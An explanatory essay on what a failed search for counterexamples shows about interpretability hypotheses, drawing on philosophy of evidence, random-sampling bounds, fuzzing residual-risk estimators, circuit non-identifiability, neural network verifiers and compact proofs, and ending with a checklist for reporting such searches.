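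Sober also gives the example of a fishing net with holes that let small fish through. Catching nothing in that net is no evidence about whether the lake contains small fish. Similarly, a searcher that only writes inputs can't find the flaws in the True-or-False network that appear only when someone swaps an activation, so its failure to find any doesn't change the probability that they exist.

These comparisons need a specific alternative to the hypothesis, but "the hypothesis is false" covers many possible mechanisms. This is another reason to report a separate hit rate for each kind of flaw.

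### Where the accounts give different advice

Suppose researchers already have good reasons to think a claim is 95% likely, and a searcher with a 9% hit rate finds no counterexample. The Bayesian calculation raises the probability to 95.4%, which may be high enough to act on. Mayo would say the search itself has added nothing worth reporting. Popper would call the claim barely corroborated. Sober would say the result favours the claim by 1.1 to 1, and leave open whether to believe it.

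Suppose a surprising claim has a 2% chance of being true, and a searcher with a 90% hit rate finds nothing. The claim now has about a 17% chance of being true, so it is still probably false. On Mayo's account, however, it has passed a demanding test. Popper would be especially interested in it because it was so unlikely to survive. Someone choosing what to investigate next could reasonably follow Popper, but an operator deciding whether to trust a monitor needs to know the 17% probability.

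Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, points out that scientists who study the distant past often treat missing evidence as informative even though they had little chance of finding any. Brewer defends the practice because it directs attention to auxiliary hypotheses, the background assumptions that connect the main hypothesis to observations. A weak agent's failed search can be similarly useful if it leads researchers to ask whether the agent's swaps worked, or whether it could have written the right kind of sentence. They would still need the answers before counting the failure as evidence for the hypothesis.

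### What random sampling rules out

Random sampling is the one kind of search whose hit rate researchers can calculate without planting any flaws. If a hypothesis fails on a share $p$ of the inputs in scope, $n$ independent random inputs will all miss the failures with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at the 95% level:

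$$n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. A clean sample of 300 inputs therefore puts an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, as in the earlier certificate example, and a clean sample of 3 million lowers that bound to about one in a million.

If the true failure rate were 1%, a sample of 300 would have contained at least one failure 95% of the time. By Mayo's standard, finding none is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1%. It is poor evidence that the rate is below 0.1%, because at that rate the sample would have contained a failure only 26% of the time.

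The limit applies only to the distribution that supplied the inputs. If researchers draw 800 sentences from the indirect-object dataset and see no failures, they can put an upper limit of about 0.4% on the overall failure rate. But the dataset has eight objects, so only about 100 of those sentences mention a necklace, and the limit for them is about 3%. The 3% limit is the relevant one if the claim later has to hold for text in which necklaces are common.

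Random sampling gives the least evidence about rare triggers. If a network misbehaves on one input in a billion, a million random inputs have about a 0.1% chance of including such an input, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 3 billion. A rare trigger can be as simple as a pair of tokens. If all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2 small's vocabulary were equally likely, a particular pair would appear at two given positions about once in 2.5 billion inputs, but anyone who knew the pair could type it.

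A searcher that learns from its results has a much better chance of finding such a trigger, but the simple limit no longer applies, because the formula assumes that every input is drawn independently from the same distribution. A searcher might write one promising sentence and then 2,999 small variations on it. If none fails, that doesn't show that the failure rate across the whole scope is below 0.1%, because the searcher has examined only a small part of it. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the same problem in automated testing, where earlier results influence which inputs come next. It suggests adapting corrections that ecologists use when they concentrate a survey on places where they have already found a species. Researchers can avoid the problem by adding a separate random sample, to which the simple limit still applies whatever the adaptive search does.

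### Residual risk in software testing

Software engineers have studied failed searches for longer than interpretability researchers have. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to look for crashes and security flaws. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) examines what a fuzzing run that finds none shows about the residual risk, which is the probability that the next input would reveal a bug.

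A run without bugs contains no direct information about how common bugs are, so Böhme uses the other things the fuzzer discovers, such as new paths through the program. He compares them to species. If ecologists survey a forest and see many species exactly once, there are probably more that they have not seen at all. The Good–Turing estimator turns this into a number:

$$\hat{U}=\frac{\text{kinds of behaviour seen exactly once}}{\text{number of inputs tested}}$$

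The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains the Good-Turing estimator, which estimates the chance that the next input will show a new kind of behaviour. If each input shows one kind, and 12 kinds have appeared exactly once in 10,000 inputs, that chance is about 0.12%. A bug not yet seen would be a new kind of behaviour, so the chance that the next input reveals one should be no higher. Böhme tested such estimators on six programs, over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, and found them reasonably accurate even though the fuzzer adapted its search.

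Later work found problems in both directions. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) shows that the estimate can be badly wrong because one input can exercise many parts of a program. In the paper's example, 99 runs leave four parts of the code that the fuzzer has reached exactly once, so the estimate is 0.04. The hundredth run enters a long, rarely used branch, which raises the count to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21, an impossible value for a probability. The paper's method instead counts the runs that reach any part of the code seen only once. Three of the 100 runs do, which gives an estimate of 0.03. On real programs, this method had about a fifth of the older estimator's median error.

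Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz reported at the software engineering conference ESEC/FSE (2021) that estimators designed for random fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk when the fuzzer adapts. An adaptive search gets better at reaching new behaviour as it goes on, so its early results are a poor guide to what it will find next. For anyone deciding whether to stop, underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it.

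Researchers could try a similar estimate on a neural network, for example by running 1,000 random sentences through the indirect-object circuit and the full model, then grouping the sentences by which omitted heads have a noticeable effect. If many combinations of heads appear only once, the search has probably missed some of the ways the circuit can differ from the model. The estimate would depend on what counts as a noticeable effect, and nobody has shown that such groups predict counterexamples.

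*Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (Baez, 2025) uses the sizes of the differences found so far to estimate how much larger the next record could be. Differential fuzzing searches for inputs that make two outputs or behaviours differ as much as possible, much as a searcher might look for the largest gap between a circuit and a model. The estimate comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics. In tests on Java libraries, it let Baez stop early and save tens of millions of executed instructions on average. The method should suit gaps that grow gradually from one input to the next. It would not work for a trigger that has no effect until the exact words appear, because there would be no smaller differences to extrapolate from.

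*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) is more pessimistic. It concludes that a fuzzer running for 300 hours and finding nothing provides little or no evidence about what remains. Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching two samples and counting the fish that appear in both. If one searcher found 20 software flaws, another found 15, and five were the same, the same method would suggest a total of 60. But the method requires independent samples and a way to tell when two flaws are the same, and neither is available for software. It also gives no estimate when both searchers find nothing.

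Böhme's estimates and this objection are partly about different things. The residual risk concerns the next input from the same fuzzer, so a low value means that continuing the same search is unlikely to be worthwhile. It is much weaker evidence about how many flaws a different searcher could find.

### Several mechanisms can pass the same tests

Even a perfect search can leave the mechanism undecided, because a false hypothesis may make the same predictions as the true one on every test in scope. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to check almost exhaustively. They call a method identifiable if its criteria single out one explanation.

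The first network Méloux and colleagues studied computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check for "only the first is 1" and "only the second is 1" separately and combine the results. The network has two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues tested every circuit in it by deleting everything else, and found 85 that still gave perfect answers. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates, and found an average of about 536 readings per circuit that fitted its activations.

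They also tried the opposite approach, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for places in the network that could implement them. Both algorithms passed the interchange intervention test perfectly, with 159 successful placements in all. A searcher that applied the same test to any of these placements would find no counterexample.

Other small networks gave similar results. None had exactly one interpretation under the first approach, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement under the second. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced that number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

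These networks are far simpler than a language model, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might be smaller in larger models. Their criteria were also less demanding than a full set of tests. For instance, a circuit had to work on its own, but the rest of the network did not have to fail without it. More kinds of test would eliminate some of the 85 circuits, but they would have to eliminate all but one before passing the tests could identify a single mechanism.

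Some of the variety among interpretations is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any circuit has several correct interpretations at different levels of detail, including the useless one in which the circuit is its own explanation. "The head finds the repeated name" and a step-by-step account of how it does so can both be true. The difficult cases are accounts that contradict each other at the same level of detail.

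In the Bayesian calculation, false rivals that make the same predictions as the hypothesis on the available tests limit the hit rate. If such rivals account for a fifth of the probability that the hypothesis is false, a searcher using only those tests can have a hit rate of at most 80%, and a failed search can multiply the odds that the hypothesis is true by at most five. More runs won't raise these limits because the tests can't distinguish the hypothesis from those rivals, which is also why a certificate is impossible when the information distance is zero.

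Méloux and colleagues suggest that people may not always need a unique explanation if the one they have predicts the network's behaviour and helps them control it. For example, physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results. Their suggestion is reassuring only while the network stays within the tested scope.

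Behaviour alone does not settle which mechanism a model uses. He et al. trained 30 recurrent networks that all solved their task perfectly. The smallest set of units that carried the answer contained two units in 10 networks, three in 19, and four in one. In a language model, the smallest sufficient set of heads grew from two to three and then shrank back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed about the same. A search that finds no counterexample is therefore evidence only about the weights it tested, and researchers need to repeat it after further training.

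### Claims that survive because they say little

A hypothesis can also survive because hardly anything would refute it. For example, "This head carries some information about the names" is true of many heads in GPT-2 small. If a searcher with a hit rate of 99% failed to refute it, that would be good evidence that the claim is true, but researchers would learn little about the head.

The same thing happens when an author sets a wide tolerance or a narrow scope. Researchers can detect this with a control, in which they give the searcher the same claim about a randomly chosen head or an untrained copy of the network. If the claim survives there too, its survival in the original network is not specific evidence for the mechanism. This control would have revealed the problem with the flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues, which fitted networks that had learned nothing.

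One advantage of a narrow scope is that a computer may be able to check every case. A template filled with two different names from a list of 100 gives 9,900 sentences. GPT-2 small can process all of them, and finding no failure would prove the claim for that template and those names. There are about 98 million ways to swap one activation between two of these sentences. Testing them all would take a lot of computing, but it is feasible for such a small model.

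### When finding nothing is a proof

Solver-based verification can cover infinitely many inputs without trying each one. Researchers supply a network, a range of permitted inputs, and a description of what counts as a violation. A program called a verifier then proves that no violation exists, finds one, or runs out of time.

Many verifiers use a method called branch and bound. Take a tiny network that receives a number $x$ between −1 and 1 and outputs

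$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The claim is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. Each of the two terms lies between 0 and 1, so a quick calculation shows only that $y$ is at most 2. The verifier then splits the problem. If $x$ is positive, the second term is zero and $y$ is at most 1. If $x$ is negative, the first term is zero and $y$ is again at most 1. This covers every case, so the claim is proved.

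Each additional unit that could be on or off may double the number of cases to check, so the worst-case running time grows exponentially. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, note that verifiers for large networks therefore routinely stop at a time limit. Their method, designed for this situation, sorts the parts of an image into those the verifier has proved irrelevant to the classification, those for which it has found a change that alters the result, and those that remain unknown. They applied it to image classifiers with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs.

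Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the networks that current verifiers compete on:

| Network | Size | Inputs in scope |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 neurons | Ranges of five measurements |
| Text filter | One hidden layer of 128 units | Regions around numerical summaries of sentences |
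| Vision transformers | Two or three layers, three heads each | Changes of up to 1/255 in each pixel value |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | Changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 |

Verifiers do not solve all the problems that the organisers set. In a separate test in the same report, the leading verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 claims about image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. It ran out of time on 2,994, or 5%. For one classifier, the figure was 14%.

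The number of parameters can also give the wrong impression of how much has been proved. Proving that VGG-16 gives the same answer when one pixel changes is much easier than proving something about every photograph. The text filter takes summaries from a separate language model as input, and the proof does not cover that model.

Verifiers contain bugs too. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. One of its benchmarks includes hidden counterexamples that are hard to find with standard attacks, to catch verifiers that "prove" false claims. Many verifiers also reason about exact numbers while computers round them, so the network that runs differs slightly from the one in the proof. Ladner and colleagues say that a counterexample very close to the limit may be valid on one system but not on another.

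### Proving that a circuit matches the model

Most verification checks a network's outputs, but the same tools can test a claim about a circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* joins a copy of the circuit to the full model and gives both the same input. The verifier covers a continuous region of inputs. It either finds an input for which the two outputs differ by more than the tolerance or proves that the region contains none.

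The paper compared this method with one that checks only sampled inputs. On four image datasets, the circuits found by the sampling-based method passed all of its checks. When the verifier examined the regions around the sampled inputs, between 9.5% and 46.5% of these circuits met the same tolerance throughout. All the circuits found with the verifier met it, and they were only slightly larger. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they averaged 19 components instead of 16.

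The results show that finding no counterexamples in a sample is weak evidence about nearby inputs. The verifier provides certainty but is much slower, taking about 50 minutes to find one CIFAR-10 circuit, compared with less than a quarter of a second for sampling. The networks were small vision models of the kind used in the verification competition. According to the paper, current verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

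### Proofs that use the explanation

A good mechanistic explanation should make a network easier to reason about. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use this idea to test explanations in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. For comparison, GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters.

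There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. Doing so proves the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs that used what they had learned about the mechanism. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Its attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

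One proof uses these facts to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. For the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out, it assumes the worst possible effect. The result is a guaranteed minimum accuracy:

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check the model's three main pathways separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
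| Use more of the explanation to shorten the proof | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also simplify two of the pathways | 2²¹ | 61.0% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Even shorter proofs guarantee much less because the explanation is not exact. For example, the effect of a number's position on the head's attention looks like noise, and setting it to zero leaves the accuracy practically unchanged. But a proof can't rely on small errors cancelling out. It has to cover the case where they all add up in the wrong direction, and this worst-case error grows quickly as it passes through more components. Gross and colleagues identify this as a key obstacle to using the method on larger models.

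The guaranteed accuracy holds even if the explanation is wrong, because everything the proof relies on is checked against the weights. A bad explanation produces a weak guarantee or a long proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a way to score explanations for accuracy and simplicity together. A short proof with a strong guarantee is good evidence that the explanation describes something real in the model, but the theorem is only about the model's performance. Proving that a particular head does a particular job requires stating that claim separately.

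### What a report of a failed search should disclose

Language models are too large for most of these proofs, so people will usually have to interpret a search that could have missed something. "The searcher found no counterexample" is not enough for this. A reader also needs to know:

- the exact hypothesis, including its scope and tolerance, and the version of the model
- how many tests the searcher drew at random and from what distribution, and how many it chose itself
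- which kinds of intervention it could make, and which parts of the scope it never reached
- its hit rate on each kind of flaw, how the researchers measured it, and how often it refuted true hypotheses
- how many searches they ran, and whether those searches tended to miss the same flaws
- the closest the hypothesis came to failing, and any counterexamples that people rejected, with their reasons
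- which rival explanations make the same predictions on every test
- why the search stopped, and which tests crashed or ran out of time

For the earlier claim about a head that copies the repeated name, an imaginary report might read:

The searcher tested one copy of GPT-2 small. It ran 3,000 swaps that a script had picked at random from the stated scope, then 20,000 of its own choosing, and found no failure before its budget ran out. In the closest case, changing the name reduced the induction heads' attention by 54%, and the claim requires at least 50%. In earlier tests on small networks with known mechanisms, the searcher refuted 32 of 40 false claims about where a head attends, 12 of 40 false claims about what a head copies, and none of 40 true claims.

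Judging by the random swaps, fewer than about 0.1% of the swaps in scope are likely to fail. The hit rates are 80% for claims about attention and 30% for claims about copying, although both may be lower on GPT-2 small than on the small networks. If they hold for GPT-2 small, a search that finds nothing would raise the probability of the attention claim from 50% to 83%, and that of the copying claim from 50% to only 59%. The next search should therefore concentrate on copying, and could begin with sentences similar to the one that produced the 54%.
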